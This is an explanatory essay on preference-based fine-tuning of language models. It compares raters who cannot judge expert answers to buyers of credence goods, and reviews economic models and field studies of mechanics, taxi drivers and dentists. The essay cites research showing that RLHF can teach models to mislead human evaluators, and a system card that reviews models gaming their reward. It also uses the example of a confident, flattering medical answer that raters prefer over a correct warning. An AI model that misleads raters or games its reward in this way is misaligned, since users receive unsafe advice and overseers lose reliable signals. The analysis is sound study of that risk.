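# Training on human preferences when raters cannot judge expert quality

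## Human preference training and the kinds of goods buyers can judge

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows raters two answers to the same request, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is useful for the many requests, such as writing a polite letter of complaint, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people recognize one when they read it. Answers to questions in medicine, law or engineering are harder to judge, because a rater without expertise in the field may be unable to tell a right answer from one that only looks right.

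Economists have studied a similar difficulty since the early 1970s in markets such as car repair and medical care, where the seller works out what the buyer needs and then sells it. They call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge, even after using it, whether it was what they needed.

Suppose a woman who takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can injure the kidneys when combined with those medicines, so a good answer would advise against it and refer her to a pharmacist for an alternative. Suppose the chatbot can produce two answers. The first explains, warmly and confidently, that ibuprofen is safe for most adults if they take it with food, and adds some advice on stretching. The second is shorter and drier, and warns her about the interaction. Almost nothing in the first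 answer is false, and a rater who has never heard of the interaction may well prefer it.

### How the training works

Preference training starts from a model that can already write fluent answers. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers on different draws. The developer samples two answers and a rater marks the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each comparison with four entries: the prompt *x*, the two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a label *Z* that is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise.

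Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every answer that a model produces during training. The developer therefore uses their comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgments and gives each answer a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength *p* greater than zero, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). If the strength is the exponential of a score *r*, so that *p* = *e*ʳ, the formula for two answers A and B to the prompt *x* becomes

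$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because only the difference matters.

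The developer fits the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) expresses this as maximizing the average of log σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)) over all pairs, where *y*⁺ is the answer the rater chose and *y*⁻ is the one the rater rejected. If 70 of 100 raters choose the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, whatever their reasons, the best-fitting lead for that answer is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points.

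The last step is to train the language model against these scores. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

Here π is the model in training, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt. 𝔼 is the average over prompts from a collection 𝒟 and over the answers sampled from the model, so the first term is the average score. In the second term, π_ref is the starting model and *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model favors answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number β, greater than zero, sets the strength of the penalty, which is meant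 to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) uses α instead of β. Developers typically pursue the objective with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and shifts probability toward those that score well.

This objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), which is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. The result depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model gives only the reassuring and the warning answer, each half the time, and the reassuring answer scores 0.85 points higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the reassuring answer 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds of 7 to 3 rise to their tenth power,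 nearly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost always gives the answer that 70% of raters preferred.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same preference pairs, a method known as direct preference optimization (DPO).

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. *R** is what the developer wants, such as correctness as judged by a group of experts with no time limit. *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ is the judgment of individual people, who are usually in a hurry. *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ is the cheap automatic substitute, typically a reward model, that training maximizes. A developer who wants *R** but cannot afford to measure it collects *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ and optimizes *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ, which inherits the weaknesses of the people whose judgments it imitates. The paper cites earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors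 and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

Raters are also sometimes careless. Liu and colleagues report noise rates above 20% in many datasets, and they model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If attentive raters would choose the warning answer 90% of the time and half of all labels are coin flips, the recorded share falls to 70%. This narrows the gap between the two scores but leaves the better answer ahead. However, a mistake that most attentive raters share can put the worse answer ahead, and collecting more labels from similar people only confirms the result.

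### What human raters still contribute

Developers now have sources of reward besides human comparisons. When a program can check the result, for example by running code against tests, they can reward the model automatically. They can also use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers. It is hard to establish from what the laboratories publish how much weight they still give to human preferences.

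Human preferences clearly still carry some weight in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training texts. It also states that chats may be used in training when users report feedback with the thumbs buttons. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. The GPT-5 system card, as quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That wording would cover preference comparisons, but also example answers that trainers write themselves.

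None of these passages gives a proportion. The summary for Claude Opus 5 does not separate comparisons by people from comparisons by an AI judge, and it reports that other models generated part of the training data. Anthropic says its later training stages aim to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a written constitution, so raters' preferences are at most one means to that end. The same system card includes a review of the reinforcement learning environments for cases in which the model gamed its reward, which shows that much besides comparisons shapes a current model. It is reasonable to treat human preference as an influence of unknown size. It probably counts for more where no program can check the answer, as with the ibuprofen question, which a person or a model has to judge.

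### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted the qualities of products by when a buyer can discover them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates the distinction. It gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, which the buyer learns only after the purchase. Later authors often apply the distinction to whole goods instead of qualities. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists clothes as search goods and wine as an experience good, and distinguishes both from ordinary goods such as petrol, which everybody already knows.

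Nelson wanted to know what keeps sellers' claims honest. A buyer who can inspect a dress will notice before paying if it does not match the advertisement. A buyer of tuna can mainly respond by refusing to buy the brand again. This is a weaker check on sellers, as Nelson's example of a stomach remedy shows. The maker has good reason to say truthfully what the remedy is for, since customers who bought it for some other ailment would not buy it again. But the maker would call it the most soothing remedy on the market even if it were the least soothing.

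Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to the classification. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace fraud in markets for these goods to two conditions. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what service is needed, and it is cheaper for one supplier to provide both the diagnosis and the service. The supplier who makes the diagnosis therefore profits from the service it recommends. Afterwards, the customer can usually judge whether the service solved the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

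Refusing to come back is then a poor defense, because customers may not know they were cheated. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs just as it would have after the adjustment, and the owner does not notice the difference. Better wine is always worth more to the drinker, but as Dulleck and colleagues point out, every sufficient quality of a credence good is worth the same to the buyer. Because the buyer does not know what quality is sufficient, the seller can provide too little, provide too much, or charge for work never done.

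### Two definitions of a credence good

Dulleck and colleagues distinguish two senses of "credence good" in the literature. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but do observe the benefit of what they get, like the car owner who can see whether the car runs. In the second, buyers know what they want but can observe neither what they got nor its benefit. The standard examples are organic food, electricity from low-emission plants, and tuna from boats that spare dolphins. The taste of the same tuna is still an experience quality, which supports Nelson's practice of classifying qualities rather than goods. Dulleck and colleagues adopt the first sense, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer did in their earlier survey.

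*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) describes medical advice as a classic example of a credence good, but medical advice can fit either definition. If the woman follows the reassuring answer and her back stops hurting, she has observed a benefit but does not know whether a safer painkiller would have worked as well, which fits the first definition. The effect on her kidneys is closer to the second, because early kidney damage often causes no symptoms and she may never observe whether the advice protected or harmed her.

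Even an outcome that the buyer feels can mislead. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives two examples. A patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix does as well as one whose appendix was diseased. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt, and the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. Similarly, a person who takes ibuprofen against good advice and comes to no harm has learned very little about the advice.

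### The rater is not the user

In the markets that economists study, the person who chooses and pays the expert also lives with the result. Preference training splits these roles between raters, whose comparisons of answers steer the training, and users, who later ask the model questions and act on its answers.

The division matters because the rater usually never learns how the advice turned out. The rater reads two texts, marks one and moves on to the next pair. The four-part record of a comparison has no entry for an outcome, and in most cases there is no outcome yet because nobody has acted on the advice. The developer also has little feedback to give the rater. Liu and colleagues observe that preference data typically lack a true label for each item, and that the finished model's performance is an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one rater's effort.

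Whether a quality of an answer is a search, experience or credence quality depends on who is judging it. Tone, length and layout are search qualities for everyone, because they are visible on the page. The taste of a dish is an experience quality for the user who cooks it, but a rater who only reads the recipe has to take it on trust. The user who asks the ibuprofen question at least partly fits the first definition of a buyer, because she will notice whether her back still hurts. A lay rater has the disadvantages described in both definitions, since he doesn't know what the patient needed and doesn't see whether the answer helped. A physician who works as a rater can judge what the patient needed but still doesn't see the result.

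Sometimes the rater is also the user. On Chatbot Arena, a public website whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train one of their reward models, people enter their own prompts, compare two models' outputs and vote for the better one. The thumbs buttons in a chat window also collect ratings from users. These people know their own circumstances, which a hired rater does not, but they generally vote on what they have just read. A user could go back and press thumbs-down after a bad result from the kidney clinic, but she would first have to connect the result with the chat.

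## Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging in theory and in the laboratory

A seller who knows more than the buyer can cheat in three ways, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) illustrate in *Credence goods in the literature* with a car whose radiator leaks. Undertreatment is replacing only a gasket when the radiator is broken, so that the leak may return within days. Overtreatment is replacing the whole radiator when a gasket would have stopped the leak. The car runs, but the owner has paid for more than the problem required. Overcharging is fitting a gasket and billing for a radiator.

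Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labor. Overcharging initially just moves money from the owner to the mechanic, but it does wider damage if owners who fear it put off repairs. A mechanic who can bill for a radiator without installing it has no reason to install it, because the radiator costs money and the bill is the same either way. Overtreatment therefore pays only when the customer can check what the mechanic installed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. This should prevent overcharging, but whether the customer also gets the right repair depends on the mechanic's prices.

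### A model with two problems and two treatments

By 2006, economists had published many models of such markets, but models that seemed similar reached contradictory conclusions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a simple model in which dropping one assumption or another reproduces most of the earlier results.

Buyers in the model know that they have a problem but not whether it is small or large. It is large with probability *h*. The seller can provide a small treatment, which solves only small problems, or a more expensive large treatment, which solves both. A solved problem is worth *v* to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The seller first posts a price for each treatment. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to enter. If the buyer enters, the seller finds out whether the problem is small or large, provides one of the treatments and charges one of the posted prices.

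Dulleck and colleagues used a version with specific numbers in their 2011 laboratory experiment. Half of buyers need the large treatment, so *h* is 0.5, and a solved problem is worth 10. The small treatment costs the seller 2 and the large one 6. Diagnosis is free and always correct. If they don't trade, the buyer and seller each receive 1.6. Prices must be whole numbers.

Honest treatment costs 4 on average and produces a benefit of 10, which leaves 6 for the two sides to share. If they did not trade, they would have only 3.2 between them, so both can gain from an honest trade. But a buyer whose problem is solved cannot tell whether the treatment was the right one. The buyer can be sure only if the problem remains unsolved, which means that they needed the large treatment and received the small one.

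### Why the market collapses without safeguards

If nothing restricts the seller's choice of treatment or bill, the seller profits most by providing the small treatment to everyone and charging the higher price. The small treatment costs 2 instead of 6, and the bill is the same either way.

Buyers can work this out before they enter. They expect the small treatment to solve their problem half the time, so their average gain is 5 minus the price. This exceeds the 1.6 they get by staying out only if the price is below 3.4, so they will pay at most 3 in whole numbers. At that price the seller earns 1 per buyer, which is less than the seller would get by staying out. No price is acceptable to both, so they don't trade, although both would gain if the seller could be trusted.

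This collapse depends on the 1.6 that buyer and seller each get by staying out. When every buyer gets the small treatment, an average trade produces a value of 5 and costs 2. That leaves 3 to share, slightly less than the 3.2 the two get in total by not trading. If staying out were worth nothing, the market would survive at a price of 5. Buyers with small problems would do well, but those with large problems would pay 5 and get nothing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market survives in this form whenever a solved problem is valuable enough. Without safeguards, then, everyone may avoid the market, or people may keep using it even though it fails everyone with a serious problem.

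### Liability and a price of 8

Under liability the seller must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. The seller also has no reason to overtreat, because the buyer cannot see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller can charge the higher price for either one. The seller therefore provides what each buyer needs and overcharges everyone who needed the small treatment.

Buyers expect this too and consider only the higher price. They are sure to get a solution worth 10, so they enter if the price is 8 or less. At 8 the seller, whose costs average 4, earns 4 per buyer. Every worthwhile trade takes place. In effect the buyer pays a flat fee for a working car, and buyers with small problems subsidize those with large ones.

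### Verifiability and equal markup

Under verifiability the buyer can observe which treatment the seller provided, so the bill has to match it. The seller can still choose the wrong treatment, and which one is tempting depends on the markups, meaning the price of each treatment minus its cost. Since the large treatment costs 4 more than the small one, a price difference below 4 makes the small treatment more profitable, and a difference above 4 favors the large one. Only a difference of exactly 4 leaves the seller with no reason to prefer either. Writing *p* for the prices and *c* for the costs, with *S* for small and *L* for large, the condition for equal markup is

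$$p_L - c_L = p_S - c_S.$$

Buyers know the costs, so they can tell from the posted prices how the seller will behave, and they adjust what they are willing to pay.

| Difference between the two prices | What the seller provides | Most that buyers accept | Seller's profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 | Always the small treatment | 3 for the small treatment | 1 |
| More than 4 | Always the large treatment | 8 for the large treatment | 2 |
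| Exactly 4 (equal markup) | What the buyer needs | 6 for the small and 10 for the large | 4 |

The average price explains the last row. With prices of 6 and 10, buyers who trust the treatment expect to pay 8 for something worth 10, which is slightly better than staying out. The seller earns 4 on either treatment.

A self-interested seller should thus choose the prices that remove the temptation to cheat. Buyers who expect the wrong treatment pay less, so the seller bears the cost of being untrustworthy. In the general model, the advantage of equal markup over the two alternatives is

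$$\underbrace{(1-h)(c_L-c_S)}_{\text{over always large}} = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{h\,\big[v-(c_L-c_S)\big]}_{\text{over always small}} = 3.$$

The first expression is the cost of unneeded large treatments. The second is the value lost by leaving large problems unsolved, minus the saving on treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see nearly equal markups in garages that bill a standard number of hours for each job at a single hourly rate.

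If liability and verifiability both hold, overtreatment is the only remaining problem, and the seller avoids it by setting prices that earn at least as much on the small treatment as on the large one. Prices of 7 and 9, or 8 and 8, work as well as 6 and 10. A taxi fare with a fixed charge plus a meter has roughly this form, since it rewards drivers for taking many short rides rather than one long detour.

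Equal markup makes the seller indifferent between the right and the wrong treatment, but gives no reason to choose the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent seller chooses the right treatment and that everybody knows this. They consider the assumption harmless because even slight guilt would lead the seller to make that choice.

### The other assumptions

In the model, liability or verifiability leads to honest treatment only if buyers have the same risk of a large problem, value a solution equally, and accept the treatment once the seller has made the diagnosis.

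Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that buyers are never identical in practice. When treatments are verifiable and buyers differ in risk, a seller who has no competitors and can offer more than one price list profits most by selling honest diagnosis at a high price to low-risk buyers and the large treatment at a low price, without a serious diagnosis, to high-risk buyers. Some high-risk buyers are therefore overtreated, because they needed only the small treatment. Low-risk buyers decline the second offer because they would probably be paying for a large treatment they do not need. In *Too Much or Too Little?*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023) also find overtreatment when buyers differ mainly in the expected cost of treating them, and a different distortion when buyers differ mainly in how much they gain from treatment.

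The second condition matters because an honest diagnosis can leave the buyer with nothing to gain from treatment. At prices of 6 and 10, a buyer who hears that the problem is large must pay 10 for something worth 10. If the buyer could still walk away and collect the 1.6, the price of the large treatment could not exceed 8, and the honest price list would be 4 and 8. The seller's profit would fall from 4 to 2, which the seller could also earn by selling everyone the large treatment at 8. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review a 2014 model by Fong and co-authors in which buyers may refuse treatment after the diagnosis. In that model, sellers sometimes overtreat or undertreat everyone, depending on the likelihood and stakes of the two problems.

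Under liability, buyers' freedom to leave causes a different problem. Buyers with small problems overpay when the price is flat, so a rival can attract them by offering only the small treatment at a lower price. If a second diagnosis is cheap, sellers specialize. Buyers with large problems then pay for two diagnoses, and the flat price that kept the market efficient disappears.

Buyers must also know what the treatments cost the seller, an assumption that Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call very strong. In a 2016 model by Hilger (covered in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review), some sellers are better at small repairs and others at large ones, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A price difference that gives one type equal markups on both repairs gives the other a reason to cheat. Buyers then cannot be sure from any pair of prices that a seller is honest, because one type always gains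 by copying the other's prices.

### Sellers who do too much and too little

In the basic model, any one price list gives a seller an incentive to overtreat or to undertreat, but not both. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a seller who does both, overtreating small problems and undertreating large ones. In this model, prices are fixed and the large treatment is more profitable. Some sellers are honest and the rest care only about profit. A buyer whose problem remains unsolved can go back to the same seller or, with more effort, look for another.

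An opportunistic seller recommends the large treatment for a small problem because it earns more immediately. For a large problem, the seller may first recommend the small treatment, which Xu and colleagues call a "hook". Buyers accept a cheap recommendation more readily, and when the small treatment fails they tend to return to the same seller, who then sells them the large one as well.

In this model, buyers can be worse off when a larger share of sellers is honest, because buyers become more willing to accept a recommendation and dishonest sellers take advantage of that trust. Fong and co-authors similarly found that a dishonest seller cheats under a wider range of conditions when honest sellers are present. In the model of Xu and colleagues, better diagnosis can also increase undertreatment, though giving sellers access to the buyer's earlier diagnoses can reduce it. These results hold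 for some combinations of prices, risks and search costs, and the paper does not estimate how common those combinations are.

Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2022), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, describe a market in which overtreatment can occur and large problems can go unsolved even when liability and verifiability both hold. The large problems go unsolved because buyers, who suspect overtreatment, sometimes refuse the expensive repair, not because of undertreatment. Buyers are still better protected than under liability alone, where they refuse even more often. Li and colleagues conclude that verifiability is worth adding to liability when buyers are free to refuse.

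### The 2011 experiment

The basic model predicts that either liability or verifiability alone is enough to bring a collapsed market back to full efficiency. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 undergraduates. They divided the students among 16 conditions, which covered every combination of the presence or absence of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition.

Participants played in groups of eight, with four sellers and four buyers who kept their roles for all 16 periods. In the conditions without competition, the software paired them at random each period. Participants had to answer control questions about the rules correctly before they could play, and they earned 14 euros on average. The software enforced the safeguards by removing options. Under liability, for example, a seller whose buyer had a large problem could not select the small treatment.

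Buyers saw their earnings after each period, so they could tell whether the seller had solved their problem and which price they had paid. They always noticed undertreatment, unlike a rater who never learns how the advice turned out. They could not detect overtreatment or overcharging.

The table gives the results for the four conditions without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains over staying out that participants achieved. The undertreatment rate covers only buyers who needed the large treatment, and the overcharging rate covers only those who needed the small one.

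| | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted efficiency | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Observed efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Encounters that led to a trade | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overcharging | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Buyers' average earnings | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |
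| Sellers' average earnings | 2.69 | 2.58 | 3.44 | 3.10 |

Liability worked almost as the theory predicted. Under liability alone, more than 80% of trades took place at price lists with a higher price of 8, exactly the predicted value. Overcharging was common but cost buyers little, because most sellers posted two prices that were close together. Buyers paid more with liability, 7.77 on average, compared with 7.08 with no safeguard and 6.44 with verifiability. They were still better off, because an unsolved problem cost them far more than the difference.

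Without safeguards the market shrank but did not collapse. Buyers still entered about half the time, even though they earned less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. They were slow to learn, partly because a buyer with a small problem cannot experience undertreatment. Buyers entered 57% of the time in the period after a sufficient treatment, compared with 32% after undertreatment. Trade declined steadily over the 16 periods in both conditions without liability, so a longer experiment might have come closer to the predicted collapse.

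Verifiability had no significant effect on trade or efficiency. Undertreatment was as common as with no safeguard, and buyers earned practically the same.

### Why verifiability failed

The immediate reason was that, with verifiability alone, about 95% of the price lists rewarded undertreatment and only about 4% had equal markups. The most common list, with 38% of cases, was 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the large one. A seller with these prices earned 4 on the small treatment and 2 on the large one. Undertreating a buyer with a large problem therefore earned the seller 2 more, while the buyer lost 6 instead of gaining 2.

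Prices of 6 and 8 were probably popular because they look fair. If the seller always provides the right treatment and charges for it correctly, each side earns 3 on average. Sellers seem to have chosen prices that would divide the gains from honest treatment fairly, and many then made extra profit at those prices by undertreating.

Sellers who posted equal-markup price lists still overtreated 40% of the buyers who needed only the small treatment, compared with 5% in the condition as a whole. The 40% figure rests on a small number of trades, because only 4% of the roughly 700 lists posted by the 44 sellers in this condition had equal markups, which is fewer than 30 lists. Even so, it casts doubt on the assumption that indifferent sellers provide the treatment the buyer needs.

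Envy is one possible explanation. The most common equal-markup price list was 4 and 8, which gives the seller 2 on either treatment. A buyer with a small problem earns 6 from the small treatment but only 2 from the large one. An envious seller can therefore remove the inequality by providing the large treatment, without earning less.

Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, developed this into a more general explanation and tested it in new experiments with fixed prices. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that fewer than a quarter of the sellers behaved like the purely self-interested seller of the standard model. The others differed in how much they cared about the buyer, and some were willing to do harm.

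This mixture of motives affects the safeguards differently. With no safeguard, the theory already predicts the worst outcome, so spiteful sellers change nothing and kind ones improve it. With equal markups, the theory predicts the best outcome, so kind sellers cannot improve it, but spiteful ones can easily make it worse because hurting the buyer doesn't reduce their profit. Under liability, a seller who wants more money at the buyer's expense can overcharge, which the theory already predicts, while overtreatment would only reduce the seller's own profit. Liability therefore works with nearly any mixture of motives.

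Hilger's point about unknown costs cannot explain the laboratory result, because the experimenters read the costs aloud to everyone. Unknown costs may matter more in real markets, where few customers know what a radiator costs the garage. Buyers' behavior probably also contributed to the laboratory result. Dulleck and colleagues note that undertreatment leaves buyers with a visible loss, whereas overcharging under liability only makes a good deal slightly worse, and that people may avoid markets where they can see that a seller has cheated them.

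Dulleck and colleagues concluded that asking the mechanic to put the old parts in the trunk is not an effective remedy, although two of them had endorsed that advice five years earlier.

### Sellers who stayed honest

With no safeguard, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 periods, and 29% only ever provided the small treatment. With verifiability, 16% provided the right treatment in every period, and 39% only ever provided the small one.

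With trade at about 50%, a seller met seven or eight buyers over the whole experiment, of whom three or four had a large problem, so some of the "always honest" sellers may have had only one or two chances to undertreat. Still, a purely self-interested seller would have cheated every time, and sellers solved roughly half of the large problems they saw across all conditions without liability. Dulleck and colleagues mention moral norms, guilt and concern for the buyer's earnings as possible reasons for this honesty.

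A later experiment by Beck and co-authors, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, supports the idea that guilt plays a role. Sellers who had made a promise to the buyer undertreated and overcharged less often, although nothing forced them to keep it.

### Reputation and competition

In the reputation conditions, buyers could recognize sellers they had met before, but they did not learn how those sellers had treated anyone else. In theory, this should not make sellers more honest. Everyone knows the game ends after period 16, so a seller has no reputation to protect in that period and will cheat. Buyers expect this whatever happens in period 15, so honesty in period 15 earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

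With competition, each buyer saw the prices of all four sellers and chose a seller, who could serve up to four buyers. The theory predicts lower prices and more trade, but no better treatment when neither safeguard holds. A price of 3 gives the seller a profit of only 1 per buyer, but having several customers can make that worthwhile. Nearly all buyers then trade and receive the small treatment, and the market achieves less than a seventh of the possible gains.

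| Efficiency | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Without safeguards, competition increased trade and lowered prices, though by less than the theory predicted. The share of buyers who traded rose from 45% to 73%, and the average price paid fell from 7.08 to 5.35. Efficiency stayed low at 13%, close to the prediction. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

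Reputation without safeguards also increased trade, to 63%, and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. Buyers trusted sellers they recognized, but undertreatment did not fall and stood at 56%. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that letting sellers build a reputation can even hurt buyers by making them too trusting.

Reputation and competition helped most when combined with verifiability. With all three, undertreatment fell from 60% to 36% and efficiency rose to 46%, which is still half of what liability achieved alone. Both changes were significant. But overtreatment rose from 5% to 19%, so this market had both kinds of mistreatment, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, though repeat repairs were not the cause here.

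Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found much larger benefits from reputation in a market for experience goods. Their market corresponds to the special case of the model in which every buyer needs the large treatment. A buyer who receives the small one then always finds out, so a good record is evidence of honesty. In the 2011 experiment, half the buyers needed only the small treatment. A seller who always provided it still satisfied half the customers, so a clean record with one buyer was weak evidence of honesty.

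Later work adds a reason why price competition may undermine reputation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Mimra and co-authors in which sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Under price competition, buyers were more willing to return to a seller who had undertreated them, even at the same price. Prices were also lower on average, which made a good reputation less valuable to the seller.

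### How the laboratory differs from real markets

Liability in the experiment was perfect because the software did not allow a seller to leave a problem unsolved. A court, by contrast, has to establish afterwards what happened, and a repaired car can break down again for reasons unrelated to the mechanic. The 84% efficiency is therefore best read as an upper limit on what liability can achieve.

Sellers in the laboratory also undertreated much more than they overtreated, whereas in medicine overtreatment seems to be the larger problem. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including who sets the prices. Their sellers set their own, and nearly all chose prices that made the small treatment more profitable. Someone else usually sets doctors' fees, and some of those fees make the larger procedure more profitable, as with cesarean deliveries in some countries. Real diagnoses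 are also uncertain, so a doctor who risks a lawsuit for doing too little has a reason to do too much, and an insured patient has little reason to object.

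## Field studies of mechanics, dentists, doctors and taxi drivers

Like buyers, researchers who want to measure cheating in real markets usually don't know what the buyer needed. A medical record may show which drug a doctor prescribed, but if the diagnosis was wrong, it won't show which drug the patient needed. *Simulated patients and their reality* describes this difficulty in research on Indian health care. Field experimenters avoid it by sending undercover buyers whose needs they already know. They can then compare those needs with what the seller recommends, provides and charges for. If the buyers have the same problem but differ in one respect, such as how much they seem to know, the researchers can also see how sellers respond to that difference.

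### Passengers who knew the route, the tariff or neither

A taxi ride in an unfamiliar city is a fairly simple credence good. The driver can overtreat by taking a detour and overcharge by inflating the bill, but can hardly undertreat, because passengers know whether they have reached their destination. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas, Adrian Beck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter report on 348 rides that five undercover passengers took on 16 routes in Athens. The passengers worked in groups of three, each taking a separate taxi on the same route. One gave only the destination, in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. The fare rules are the same all over Greece, so a Greek from out of town presumably knows the tariff but not the route, while a foreigner probably knows neither.

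Drivers' detours were about twice as long for both kinds of visitor as for locals. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the foreigners, but only about 5% of the Greek speakers. The published paper, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), estimates that not knowing the tariff raised a passenger's chance of being overcharged by about 15 percentage points. Drivers therefore tended to cheat passengers on whatever the passengers could not check.

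Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, an earlier version based on 174 rides, found that drivers took Greeks from out of town on detours as long as those for foreigners, but overcharged them about as rarely as they overcharged locals. This pattern does not fit two other explanations for why drivers cheat foreigners: that foreigners find it harder to complain to the authorities, or that they are unlikely to ride with the same driver again. Under either explanation, Greeks from out of town should fall between locals and foreigners on both detours and bills.

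The detours cost passengers little. In those 174 rides, locals traveled about 5% further than the shortest route and the other passengers about 10% further. On a typical ride of 12 kilometers, the difference between the two groups comes to about 40 cents. When drivers overcharged, they took an extra €4.30 on average, usually by inventing surcharges or using the night tariff during the day. Overcharging was still much rarer than detours, perhaps because a driver can say that a longer route avoided a traffic jam but has no such excuse for using the wrong tariff.

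The tariff gave drivers some reason to take detours. Its fixed charge was just €1.16. Such a charge rewards short rides only if another passenger is waiting, but the city had about 350 taxis per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 280 in London. Still, Balafoutas reports that most drivers served passengers honestly and charged the correct fare.

### Buyers who show that they know something

Balafoutas advises buyers not to seem clueless, and suggests mentioning a fictitious doctor in the family. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) tested a related signal on dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. They sent the same young man to 180 randomly chosen dentists for a check-up, each time with the same X-ray. He had a spot of decay between two teeth, confined to the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a spot, and four reference dentists independently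 concluded that he only needed to keep brushing and have it checked in a year.

Even so, 50 of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They proposed one to six fillings each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together named at least 13 different teeth.

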